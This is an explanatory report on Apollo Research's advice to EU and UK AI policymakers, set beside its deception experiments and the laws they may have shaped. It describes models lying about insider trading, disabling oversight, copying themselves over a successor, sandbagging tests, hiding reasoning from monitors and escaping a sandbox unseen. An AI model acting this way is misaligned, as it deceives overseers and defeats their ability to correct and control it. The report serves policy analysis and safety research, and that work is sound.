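# Apollo Research's advice to European Union and British AI policymakers

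## Apollo Research, the two governments, and what counts as influence

Apollo Research is a small organisation that began in London in 2023. Its researchers test AI models for deceptive behaviour, and a handful of its staff advise governments on what to do about it. They advise the European Commission, the EU's executive, which enforces the first binding rules anywhere on the most capable AI models. They also advise the British government, which has no such rules but set up the world's first state institute for testing these models.

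### The organisation and its governance team

*Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023) introduced the organisation on the forum LessWrong on 30 May 2023, a day after the announcement on its own website. Seven people signed the post, including Marius Hobbhahn, now the chief executive. On the website, Apollo Research (2023) said its subject was deception, where a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not, and hides this from the people overseeing it. The founders wanted to audit the leading laboratories' models from outside, and planned from the start to lend technical expertise to whoever was drafting rules on auditing.

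Apollo Research had no policy post in 2023, when its funding appeal, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, listed six technical staff and a chief operating officer. A year after the launch, Apollo Research (2024) reported that it had grown from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months and now had "a small AI governance team". The team has stayed small. Apollo Research's *Team* page lists three people in governance roles, Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo and Alejandro Ortega. In 2026 Apollo, until then a nonprofit project operating under a US charity, became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose).

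Stix, who leads the team, used to work for the European Commission, one of the institutions she now advises. According to Forum Alpbach's *Charlotte Stix* profile, she was in the AI and robotics unit of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, in 2017 and 2018. There she oversaw €18 million of projects and contributed to the EU's AI strategy, according to CSaP's *Charlotte Stix*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. She then coordinated the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, as Informatik 2021's *Charlotte Stix* biography records. That is an unusual amount of inside knowledge for a team of three, but it should not count for too much, because she left the unit more than five years before the Commission created its AI Office, which now supervises general-purpose models.

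### Why deception spoils other tests

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do. Testers usually give the model a task in a mock environment and record what it does. *Our Research Agenda*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes one in which the model has a legitimate job to finish. The testers want to know whether it can smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) while doing that job, without a second model noticing.

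If the model could not smuggle out the weights in the mock environment, developers and governments then infer that it probably cannot do so in a real one. This inference depends on the model trying as hard in the test as it would elsewhere. But an AI model may recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It may then behave better than usual or deliberately perform below its ability, which they call sandbagging. A model that does this in pursuit of aims its developer or user does not share is scheming.

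If a model writes a working cyberattack during a test, it can write cyberattacks, but if it fails, it may either lack the ability or have deliberately held back, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. Regulators and companies rely on such failures as reassurance when they let a model onto the market, so deception could lead them to release a dangerous one. This is why a specialist in deception has something to offer officials whose main worry is biological weapons or hacking.

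The argument holds only if a model recognises tests and has some reason to act on that knowledge. In 2023 nobody had shown this in a leading model. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* gives 2024 as the year when scheming moved "from theory to evidence". Apollo's earliest advice to governments therefore concerned a danger that its researchers had not yet documented.

### The EU: binding duties, open details

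The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission, and its provisions apply in stages. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and are used in chatbots.

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for providers of such models. They must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, ready for the AI Office on request. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models.

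Providers of models with systemic risk carry extra duties, and these are the ones that matter most for Apollo. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, they must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers actively try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development as well as from its sale or use;
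- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Article 55 does not specify which tests count as state of the art, or whether a provider must look for scheming at all. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, a brief co-written by an officer of the AI Office, explains that legislators kept the wording broad so that it would not go out of date. Standards bodies would normally supply the detail, but they take years, so the Code of Practice supplied it instead. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code over eleven months, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

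The Code is voluntary. Companies can sign it to help show that they meet the Act's duties, or prove compliance some other way. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and the third, on safety and security, to Article 55, which concerns only a few firms. Prović reports that the drafters had 5 to 15 providers in mind, although the Act's initial threshold of 10^25 computing operations in training would have covered about 33 models in mid-2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has not signed.

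In theory, this arrangement is close to ideal for an outside adviser. The law creates the duty, a later document specifies what it requires, and the people writing that document ask for comments, though they have asked more than a thousand others too.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could only talk to providers about them. It gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, but must wait until August 2027 for models that were on the market before the duties began. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers as a series of escalating steps. The Commission can demand documents and information. If those do not suffice, it can evaluate the model itself, appoint independent experts to help, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can then order a provider to reduce a risk,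 or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It is unclear how freely the Commission will use these powers. Its help desk calls technical dialogue with providers "a first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where dialogue falls short. The AI Office also has limited capacity. An official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The first real test of the powers may come soon. In early December 2026, the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked other companies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in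 *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

An amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The law did not change the August date for general-purpose models.

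### Britain: an institute without a statute

Britain did the opposite and set up a testing body first. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the history from 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce. Its original purpose was as much industrial as protective, since ministers wanted "sovereign capabilities" and wide adoption of AI. In June 2023 Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety, and his government shifted the taskforce's focus towards safety under the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth. It was soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce ("frontier" is the usual word for the most capable models). In November, around the summit at Bletchley Park, the government converted it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

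AISI tests models before and after release, shares its findings with British and allied officials, and works with developers on fixes. It cannot order a company to do anything. Sunak argued at the time that Britain should not "rush to regulate" a technology it did not fully understand. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. It won the election and repeated the promise in its first King's Speech, but no bill followed.

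That was still the position in late 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". The committee noted that AISI depends on companies' goodwill, which guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents. Pressure had grown over the summer. In September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about several cases in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended, including one reported by AISI.

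Ministers have responded with a commitment narrower than a frontier-AI law, and its details remain open. In October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), they promised to explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider regime to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks. They explicitly included loss of control, where autonomous systems evade human oversight.

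Any influence is easier for an outsider to trace in Brussels than in London. Brussels has a published text and earlier drafts, so anyone can compare a piece of advice with the clause it may have shaped. In London, much of what matters is decided inside an institute, such as what to test, whom to hire and which contractor to use, and those decisions leave fewer documents.

### Apollo's interventions beside the official dates

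Most of the dates below for Apollo Research come from its own pages, including the list of papers that accompanies *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts*.

| Date | EU and UK milestones | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2023 | Sunak announces the summit; UK taskforce turns to safety | Launches on 29 May |
| October 2023 | | Publishes recommendations for the summit (4 October) and for the Frontier AI Taskforce (11 October) |
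| November 2023 | Bletchley summit; taskforce becomes AISI | Shows a demonstration of AI deception at the summit |
| By May 2024 | EU passes the AI Act (March) | Has an AISI contract for deception evaluations; is in touch with the EU AI Office |
| August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | |
| Late 2024 | Experts are drafting the EU Code | Advertises for an EU policy researcher; publishes evidence of scheming in leading models |
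| 2025 | Code published (10 July); general-purpose duties apply (2 August) | Publishes work on internal deployment (AI that a company uses only in-house) and on loss of control |
| May–June 2026 | | Publishes a case for deeper evaluator access (20 May) and a map of loss-of-control threats (17 June) |
| August 2026 | Commission gains enforcement powers | |
| October–November 2026 | UK ministers consider loss of control under the cyber bill; MPs report that no frontier-AI framework exists | |

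### Four tests of influence

Apollo Research gives a generous account of its own influence. In the governance overview, it writes that its work on dangerous-capability evaluations "has informed and continues to inform legislative frameworks on both sides of the Atlantic", but it does not identify any clause that the work informed. It also lists the officials it has met, from the EU AI Office and AISI to members of the House of Lords. These meetings show that Apollo has access to policymakers, but not that it changed their decisions.

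There is an opposite difficulty. In the late-2024 job advertisement, Apollo Research's *EU Policy Researcher*, the team told applicants that most of its work was "non-public and shared directly with key decision-makers". So the public record may well understate what Apollo did, and nobody outside can say by how much. What an outsider can do is put four questions to each piece of advice that is on the record:

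1. Did the advice come before the decision?
2. Does the resulting text or action match what the adviser asked for?
3. Could somebody else have supplied the same idea?
4. Does the decision-maker acknowledge the adviser?

These kinds of evidence differ in strength. Timing can rule influence out but does little to establish it, and the relevant date is when officials decided, which may be months before publication. A match between the advice and the policy is stronger evidence when the detail is unusual, because many people would ask for "rigorous testing" but few would propose the same unusual procedure by chance. Whether the idea came from another source is the hardest question to answer, because it requires knowing what everyone else proposed, and in a consultation with a thousand participants, someone else has usually made nearly any given proposal. Acknowledgement is the closest to direct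 evidence, but officials also thank people out of politeness and often credit nobody.

Suppose a fire-safety laboratory writes to a housing ministry in March, asking it to make landlords test smoke alarms every 90 days with the mains power switched off. In September the ministry issues a rule with both requirements. An insurers' association had been asking for quarterly tests for years, so the 90-day interval is only weak evidence of the laboratory's influence. The laboratory has a strong claim to the power-off clause, because nobody else had mentioned it and the ministry's explanatory note cites the laboratory's experiments on that point. It has no claim to the rule as a whole. If a ministry draft from January turned out to contain the power-off clause, the March letter could not have been its source, however closely the wording matched.

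## The experiments Apollo showed to policymakers

Apollo first showed an experiment to governments in November 2023. Its experiments have since been the main reason for officials to listen to it, so the value of its advice depends partly on how good the experiments are.

### The trading agent of 2023

Three Apollo researchers, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, the role of an automated trader called Alpha at an invented firm, WhiteStone Inc. Hogg (2023), in *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users*, describes the scenario step by step, based on Apollo's video. The user told Alpha that the firm had had several bad quarters. A second message contained a tip about a surprise merger and a warning that WhiteStone's managers would be unhappy to find that Alpha had traded on it. GPT-4 at first declined to make the trade because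 it was too risky. Alpha then received messages that the merger would be public within hours, that a downturn could ruin the company, and that everyone was counting on Alpha. GPT-4 then bought the shares. It told its manager, "Amy", that it had relied on market information and internal discussion, and lied when she asked outright whether it had known about the merger.

The experiment took place in a simulation, with no real money. In about 75% of runs, GPT-4 made the trade and then hid the reason from its managers, according to Live Science's *ChatGPT will lie, cheat and use insider trading when under pressure*. After lying once, it stuck to the lie about 90% of the time. The researchers then varied how strongly the prompt encouraged or discouraged illegal conduct, the amount of pressure and the risk of getting caught. No version reduced the rate of insider trading or deception to zero, even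 when the prompt strongly discouraged lying. Because they had tested only one scenario, the researchers declined to draw firm conclusions about how often a model would lie in real use.

Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023) dates the presentation to 1 November and describes the audience as leaders from government, civil society and AI companies. According to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*, the presentation was given by members of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which had taken Apollo on as a partner, rather than by Apollo's staff. This was a fairly strong acknowledgement of Apollo's research, because officials don't usually present an outside group's result to foreign ministers unless they think it sound. But no particular policy followed from it. The government was already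 turning the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that week, so the demonstration can hardly have prompted that decision.

The press treated the result as more general than it was. Live Science's headline was about what ChatGPT "will" do, though the experiment involved only one imaginary company. Apollo contributed to this by describing, in its video, a real model deceiving its users "on its own, without being instructed to do so", which is accurate but leaves out how much pressure the messages applied. Hobbhahn was more careful in his BBC interview. He said that his team had had to look for the scenario, that models would not act this way in most situations, and that GPT-4 was not plotting: "It's more of an accident." But he added that the step from such models to worrying ones was "not that big". The BBC quoted no official, so its readers could judge what the taskforce thought only from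 its decision to show the experiment. OpenAI had already seen the findings, and Hobbhahn did not think they had surprised the company much.

### The scheming tests of 2024

GPT-4 had broken a rule to help its employer. Apollo's next large experiment came closer to scheming because it put models in conflict with the people running them. Alexander Meinke, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo tested six models and published the results in December 2024 as *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. OpenAI's o1 was generally the most prone to scheming and its older GPT-4o the least, according to a summary, *Models Can Use Tools in Deceptive Ways*.

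OpenAI (2024) described the design in its system card for o1, the safety report published with the model. Apollo told the model to pursue a goal strongly and gave it a computer task to carry out on its own. During the task, the model came across unambiguous evidence that its developer or user wanted something else. It could then adopt their goal, pursue its original goal openly, or pursue its original goal in secret while appearing to comply. Only the last counts as scheming. "In-context" in the paper's title means that the model picked up both the goal and the conflict during the test rather than in training.

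TIME's *New Tests Reveal AI Capacity for Deception* describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had the goal of spreading renewable energy, then found a company memo saying that profit from existing energy sources came first and that a new model would replace Claude. In its written reasoning, Claude proposed copying itself over the replacement, and then did so. When the researchers questioned it, it claimed not to know how this could have happened. The file it copied was a dummy, because Apollo had no access to the real model's weights. Apollo ran this test and others like it hundreds of times per model. In this test, the rate at which models made the copy ranged from 0.3% to 10% of runs.

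For OpenAI's own models the system card gives the following rates.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o1 without the instruction to pursue its goal strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled what looked like an oversight mechanism | 0% | 4% | 5% | about 1% or less |
| Tried to copy itself out and replace its successor | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Secretly altered data to favour its own goal | 0% | 26% | 19% | 6% |

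The last column is the most informative for a sceptic, because it is not very surprising that a model told to pursue one goal above all cuts corners. Without that instruction, most of the behaviour went away, though the secret changes to data became rarer but did not stop. When Apollo asked o1 about those changes afterwards, it denied them or invented an explanation in 99% of cases with the strong instruction and 95% without it. By contrast, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 confessed more than 80% of the time, according to TIME.

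Two further results matter more to a regulator because they concern the reliability of tests. In the first, Apollo gave models an arithmetic exam along with files revealing that a score above 50% would lead their developers to remove their mathematical ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, scoring 34% when it had reason to do badly compared with 99% when it had reason to do well. It also sandbagged when Apollo had given it no goal that mathematics would serve, and when it could not write out its reasoning first. In the second, OpenAI reported that in 37% of scenarios o1 followed its developer's goal when the set-up suggested an evaluation, but switched to its own when the set-up suggested deployment with little oversight.

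The experiments had considerable limits, which both organisations acknowledged. Apollo could not read o1's hidden reasoning and had to ask the model for short summaries of it. This restriction later became part of Apollo's case for deeper access. OpenAI noted that Apollo had built the scenarios to bring out scheming and that they did not necessarily represent ordinary use. Apollo thought o1 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe because the model was not a capable enough agent, but it had not designed the tests to measure that risk.

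Specialists disagreed about how far to trust the numbers. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, told TIME that the results were the closest he had seen to "a smoking gun". Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, found such results "often fairly fragile", since small changes to a prompt can shift them. In his experience they are often wrong by 50% but not usually by 90%. That seems a sensible margin of error for the table above. Futurism made no such allowance and used the words "Survival Instinct" to describe behaviour that appeared in 5% and 2% of runs.

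### Training against covert behaviour

In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published a joint study of a possible remedy for scheming. OpenAI did most of the training and Apollo led the evaluations and analysis, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). During the project OpenAI let Apollo read the hidden reasoning of its models o3 and o4-mini, which Apollo had not been able to do with o1.

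Scheming in the full sense requires a model to pursue a coherent aim across situations. Current models "don't really do this", Hobbhahn (2025) said in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the study. The researchers therefore counted a simpler behaviour they called covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to the task. They found covert actions in o3, o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

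The training method was deliberative alignment, a technique of OpenAI's. It worked in three steps:

1. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, the first of which forbids covert action and strategic deception. They showed it to the model while it worked on tasks that it could complete only by secretly breaking a rule. They kept the runs in which the model behaved openly and referred to the principles in its reasoning.
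2. They trained the model on those runs with the list removed, so that it had to apply the principles from memory.
3. They added reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, and rewarded only the model's actions. They left its reasoning alone here, because a model that earns rewards for good-looking reasoning may learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader.

A model could score full marks on such tasks by refusing everything, so the researchers mixed in similar ones that had an honest solution.

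They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that other researchers had built separately from the training tasks. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. These counts are cautious because, Hobbhahn said, six people spent several days reading the models' reasoning and kept a case only if the model had plainly written that it would deceive. A looser standard might double every figure. The effect lasted fairly well through further training in coding, which used more than 100 times the computing power of the anti-scheming training. The rate rose from 0.3% to 0.8%.

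A thirtyfold reduction is very good by the normal standards of machine learning, but the result was much weaker on conversations closer to real use. OpenAI has a set of conversations that resemble real ChatGPT traffic and include prompts likely to produce deception, such as falsely claiming to have fixed some code. On these, deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two reductions are not directly comparable, but it did not fully understand why the second was so much smaller.

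Evaluation awareness is one possible reason. A model could do well on the 26 evaluations because it had learned not to deceive, or because it had learned to recognise a deception test and behave well in it. Only the first would carry over to ordinary use. In roughly 5% of cases after the training, about twice as often as before, o3 stated in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. The share rose far more, from 2% to 20.6%, during one long run of ordinary capability training in an internal OpenAI model with no safety training.

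Earlier work had mostly recorded whether awareness and good behaviour occurred together, but in this study the researchers also edited the model's reasoning. They deleted passages that mentioned being in a test and let the model continue, and covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. So some of the good behaviour depended on the model's awareness of the test, though Hobbhahn thought it very unlikely that awareness explained the whole improvement.

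The problem was worse with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released around the same time. By Apollo's strictest count, the model stated in 54% of cases that it was in a test. "I cannot trust the numbers anymore," Hobbhahn told his audience. OpenAI later ran Apollo's evaluations on its own models and found that a model can correctly recognise an alignment test but misjudge which behaviour the test rewards, so awareness does not always make a model look better than it is.

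### The evidence in late 2026

Apollo's more recent work includes behaviour that its researchers did not set out to provoke. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes an example that the researchers noticed in routine test transcripts of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. The model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect its own later training. It would write, for example, that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely in future. Nothing in the test had mentioned training or future models.

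In the examples Højmark and Newman found, GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals it took to be its developer's. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well throughout training and so keep those goals. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, in which models come to reason at length about what their graders will reward. They urge developers who see such reasoning during training to disclose it publicly. This evidence avoids one old complaint, because nobody wrote a story to draw the behaviour out. But it consists of observations from transcripts, and the behaviour's frequency is given only as "occasionally".

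The British government now produces evidence of this kind itself. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, is about monitorability, or how likely a monitor is to catch a system doing something wrong. The monitor is often a second AI model that reads the first one's actions and written reasoning. AISI had warned in May that such methods could degrade, in Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues' *Loss of Oversight*, a report based partly on 25 expert interviews. By December it had measurements from its own testing of models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected.

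According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning learns less when the model can do more without writing it down. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how often this happens in real use.

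In another experiment, AISI asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the least protected version of the sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off, and excluded the 64% of all runs in which the model refused. If the model refused at that rate in this sandbox too, it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Because AISI asked the model to escape, the experiment measures its ability to do so, not its inclination.

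One of AISI's cyber tests accidentally showed inclination when AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI reported this in August and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Unlike every Apollo scenario so far, this incident was real. It shows agents exceeding their instructions, but an agent can do that without hiding anything, so the incident doesn't by itself establish scheming.

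Apollo's influence becomes harder to isolate over time. In 2023 the taskforce showed Apollo's experiment because it had little similar work of its own. An official who worries about deceptive models in late 2026 may well be worried because of a colleague's data rather than Apollo's.

### The dispute over scheming research

The most thorough criticism of this research came from inside the UK AI Security Institute, which had contracted Apollo for deception tests. Summerfield, Luettgau and ten colleagues, who all list the institute as their affiliation, published *Lessons from a Chimp* in July 2025, two months before the joint study with OpenAI. They argue that the methods were too weak to support strong claims about scheming in either direction. They do not argue that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

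Summerfield and colleagues compare scheming research to the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". This delighted researchers who already hoped that apes could form sentences. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without knowing it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a jumble of 16 signs asking for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed. Summerfield and colleagues see the same hazards in scheming research: an exciting hypothesis, a close-knit group of researchers who already expect it to be true, and a habit of reporting the most striking transcript.

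Several of their points apply to Apollo's work. One is that anecdotes spread more widely than the caveats attached to them. In March 2025 Apollo published a note on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a warning that the analysis was less rigorous than its usual standard, but others still cited it widely. Another is that many studies compare a model with perfect behaviour when they should compare it with the rate of ordinary mistakes and confusion. They also object to language that attributes a mind to the model, such as Apollo's statement in the 2024 paper that models "understand that they are scheming". They point out that an actor's convincing performance as a gangster tells the audience nothing about his own intentions.

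Summerfield and colleagues' most serious objection is to the scenarios themselves. In the 2024 tests, Apollo told models that nothing mattered except their goal, then showed them that someone wanted a different one. A model that keeps pursuing the first goal may be following the more emphatic of two instructions. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to a model that is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. They argue that the logical structure is the same, but nobody would call the model a threat to humanity if it wavered between desserts. They conclude that such results often seem threatening because of the test's cover story.

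Apollo's own data partly answer these criticisms. If o1 had only been following emphatic instructions, it should have stopped secretly changing data once Apollo removed the emphasis, but it continued to do so at a rate of 6%. GPT-4o did none of these things in the same scenarios, so the scenarios alone do not produce the behaviour. These results come from the 2024 tests, which Apollo ran hundreds of times per model and reported as rates, so the criticism that the evidence is anecdotal applies less to them than to the trading agent. The 2025 study came closer to what the critics had asked for by comparing models before and after treatment, having people check every counted case, and altering one factor in the reasoning to see what changed.

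Summerfield and colleagues also answer other likely objections. One is that there isn't time for rigour when models improve every few months. They concede that the ape comparison doesn't hold there, and that early release is sometimes right, but think researchers had come to favour speed too much. Another is that a model able to scheme is dangerous whatever its inclinations. They agree that there is a danger, but consider it to be of a different order because people can still tell a compliant model what to do. They also reject the idea that high stakes justify a lower standard of proof, arguing that work that isn't credible harms the whole field.

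The critics were largely right about method, and Apollo's later practice suggests that it had reached similar conclusions. Hobbhahn's remark that current models don't really scheme in the full sense is more modest than the title of the 2024 paper. He also called for a "science of scheming" that would establish the conditions under which the behaviour arises. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, December 2026), which had co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, made a start on this. It set out a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common. The paper addresses the complaint that the field had no theory, but neither it nor anything published since has shown that the older scenarios were realistic.

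### From a demonstration to a frequency

Scheurer and colleagues called the trading agent an "existence proof" in their paper, as Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge. An official can conclude from it that a model on public sale, even after its developer's safety training, could break the law and lie about it under pressure that a human employee might also face. It therefore makes sense to test for such behaviour. The experiment does not show how many trading agents would do the same in a real bank.

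Readers can mistake the percentages in the later studies for how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. A rate of 19% is the share of runs that showed the behaviour in scenarios Apollo chose because they were likely to produce it, so it probably overstates that frequency. Evaluation awareness can make the rate too low, because a model that recognises a test may behave better. Nobody knows which error is larger, and this may differ between models.

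Measuring how often models deceive in real use would require a sample of real use, a definition of deception that excludes honest mistakes, and a means of detection that does not rely entirely on the model's written reasoning, which AISI's findings suggest will become less informative. OpenAI published a partial attempt with o1. It ran an automated monitor on about 100,000 o1-preview responses to synthetic ChatGPT prompts, and the monitor flagged 0.17% as deceptive. In most of these, the model followed a nonexistent rule or made up a reference. The monitor found none in which the model set out to deceive the user for a purpose other than satisfying the request. But the prompts did not come from real users, and the monitor was right only 92% of the time on a small validation set, so it was not accurate enough to establish a rate this low.

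How much evidence an official needs depends on the decision. Evidence that a behaviour is possible is enough to justify requiring developers to look for it, because the effort of looking is small compared with the harm of missing it. An order to restrict or withdraw a model should rest on evidence of what that model does in use. The companies hold the records that would provide this evidence, which the European Commission can now demand but AISI can only request.

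## What Apollo asked of the British government, and what happened

In October 2023, Apollo published two sets of advice to Rishi Sunak's government, one about the coming Bletchley summit and the other about the Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's predecessor. Apollo proposed powers of inspection that month, a few weeks before AISI existed. Parliament has never given AISI the power to demand companies' records, so it can only request them.

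### The summit

Apollo Research published its first set of recommendations, *The UK AI Safety Summit*, on 4 October 2023. Apollo wanted governments to explore a common approach to classifying AI systems by the harm they could do, and to dividing responsibility among developers, the businesses that build on their models, and evaluators. It also wanted governments to cooperate on enforcement, so that careful companies would know reckless ones could not undercut them.

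Apollo also recommended that the taskforce hold two expert roundtables, one on assessing a model's risks before training begins and one on releasing models in stages, and condense the results into a brief of no more than four pages for delegates. It suggested that evaluators demonstrate their tests at the summit and answer questions about the tests' limits, and that a panel explain how regulators can use computing power to identify the models that need the closest scrutiny. Apollo warned that a regulator that relies too heavily on this measure will miss some dangerous models, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance.

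The taskforce showed delegates an evaluation, Apollo's own trading-agent experiment. This is the closest match in Britain between something Apollo asked for and something officials did, but the publication date is little help in judging whether Apollo's request led to it. Apollo wrote that it had put its ideas to the taskforce "a while back", and the government had already made evaluation part of its objectives for the summit.

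The larger requests did not get as far. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) records that 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety and agreed to an international review of the science. Eleven countries and the leading companies also agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. None of the results the report lists concerns enforcement. There was little to enforce because neither Britain nor the EU yet had binding rules for these models.

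Three years later Britain was still seeking an agreement of this kind. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue a "Manchester Compact" on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants developers to report incidents quickly and independent experts to check that the developers are managing the risks.

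### Five steps towards a regulator

The second set of advice, Apollo Research's *Recommendations for the next stages of the Frontier AI Taskforce*, followed on 11 October. Apollo argued that governments often lack the expertise to write technical rules and rely heavily on outsiders for it. The taskforce had the expertise and the backing of the state, so it could grow into a regulator in five steps:

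1. Become a hub for evaluations. The taskforce would coordinate companies, regulators and specialists at home, advise other governments, and oversee a stronger British "assurance" industry (firms that test AI systems and vouch for them).
2. Pay outside researchers, through grants for open-ended work and contracts for narrower questions, such as how to test a model's hacking ability. Academics, NGOs and companies could all apply.
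3. Give technical advice that the government must answer by law, either by setting out how it will act or by explaining why it won't. Apollo took this from the Climate Change Act 2008.
4. Review and inspect frontier models, beginning with areas that need the state's backing, such as biosecurity.
5. License AI companies, if licences ever became necessary.

The plan assumed that Britain would choose to regulate frontier models. A government that did not want to regulate them could still take the first two steps, and the British government did roughly that.

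Apollo also urged the taskforce to concentrate on national security and on failures that could spread through systems such as energy or communications. One example it gave was a confidential process for screening strategically sensitive information and, if necessary, halting its publication. Another was drawing up emergency plans with the intelligence agencies GCHQ and SIS for events such as the illegal spread of a model.

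### A hub and its grants

The taskforce grew quickly. According to the AI Security Institute, the science and technology department had one AI researcher in June 2023. By May 2024 the institute employed more than 30 technical researchers. In October 2026 the AI minister put the number of technical specialists at more than 100 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

Much of what Apollo meant by an international hub now exists. In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, a free software library for running evaluations. *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), reported that governments, companies and academics around the world were using AISI's tools by December 2025. AISI signed an agreement with its American counterpart in April 2024 and announced a partnership with the Canadian one a month later. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and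 Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

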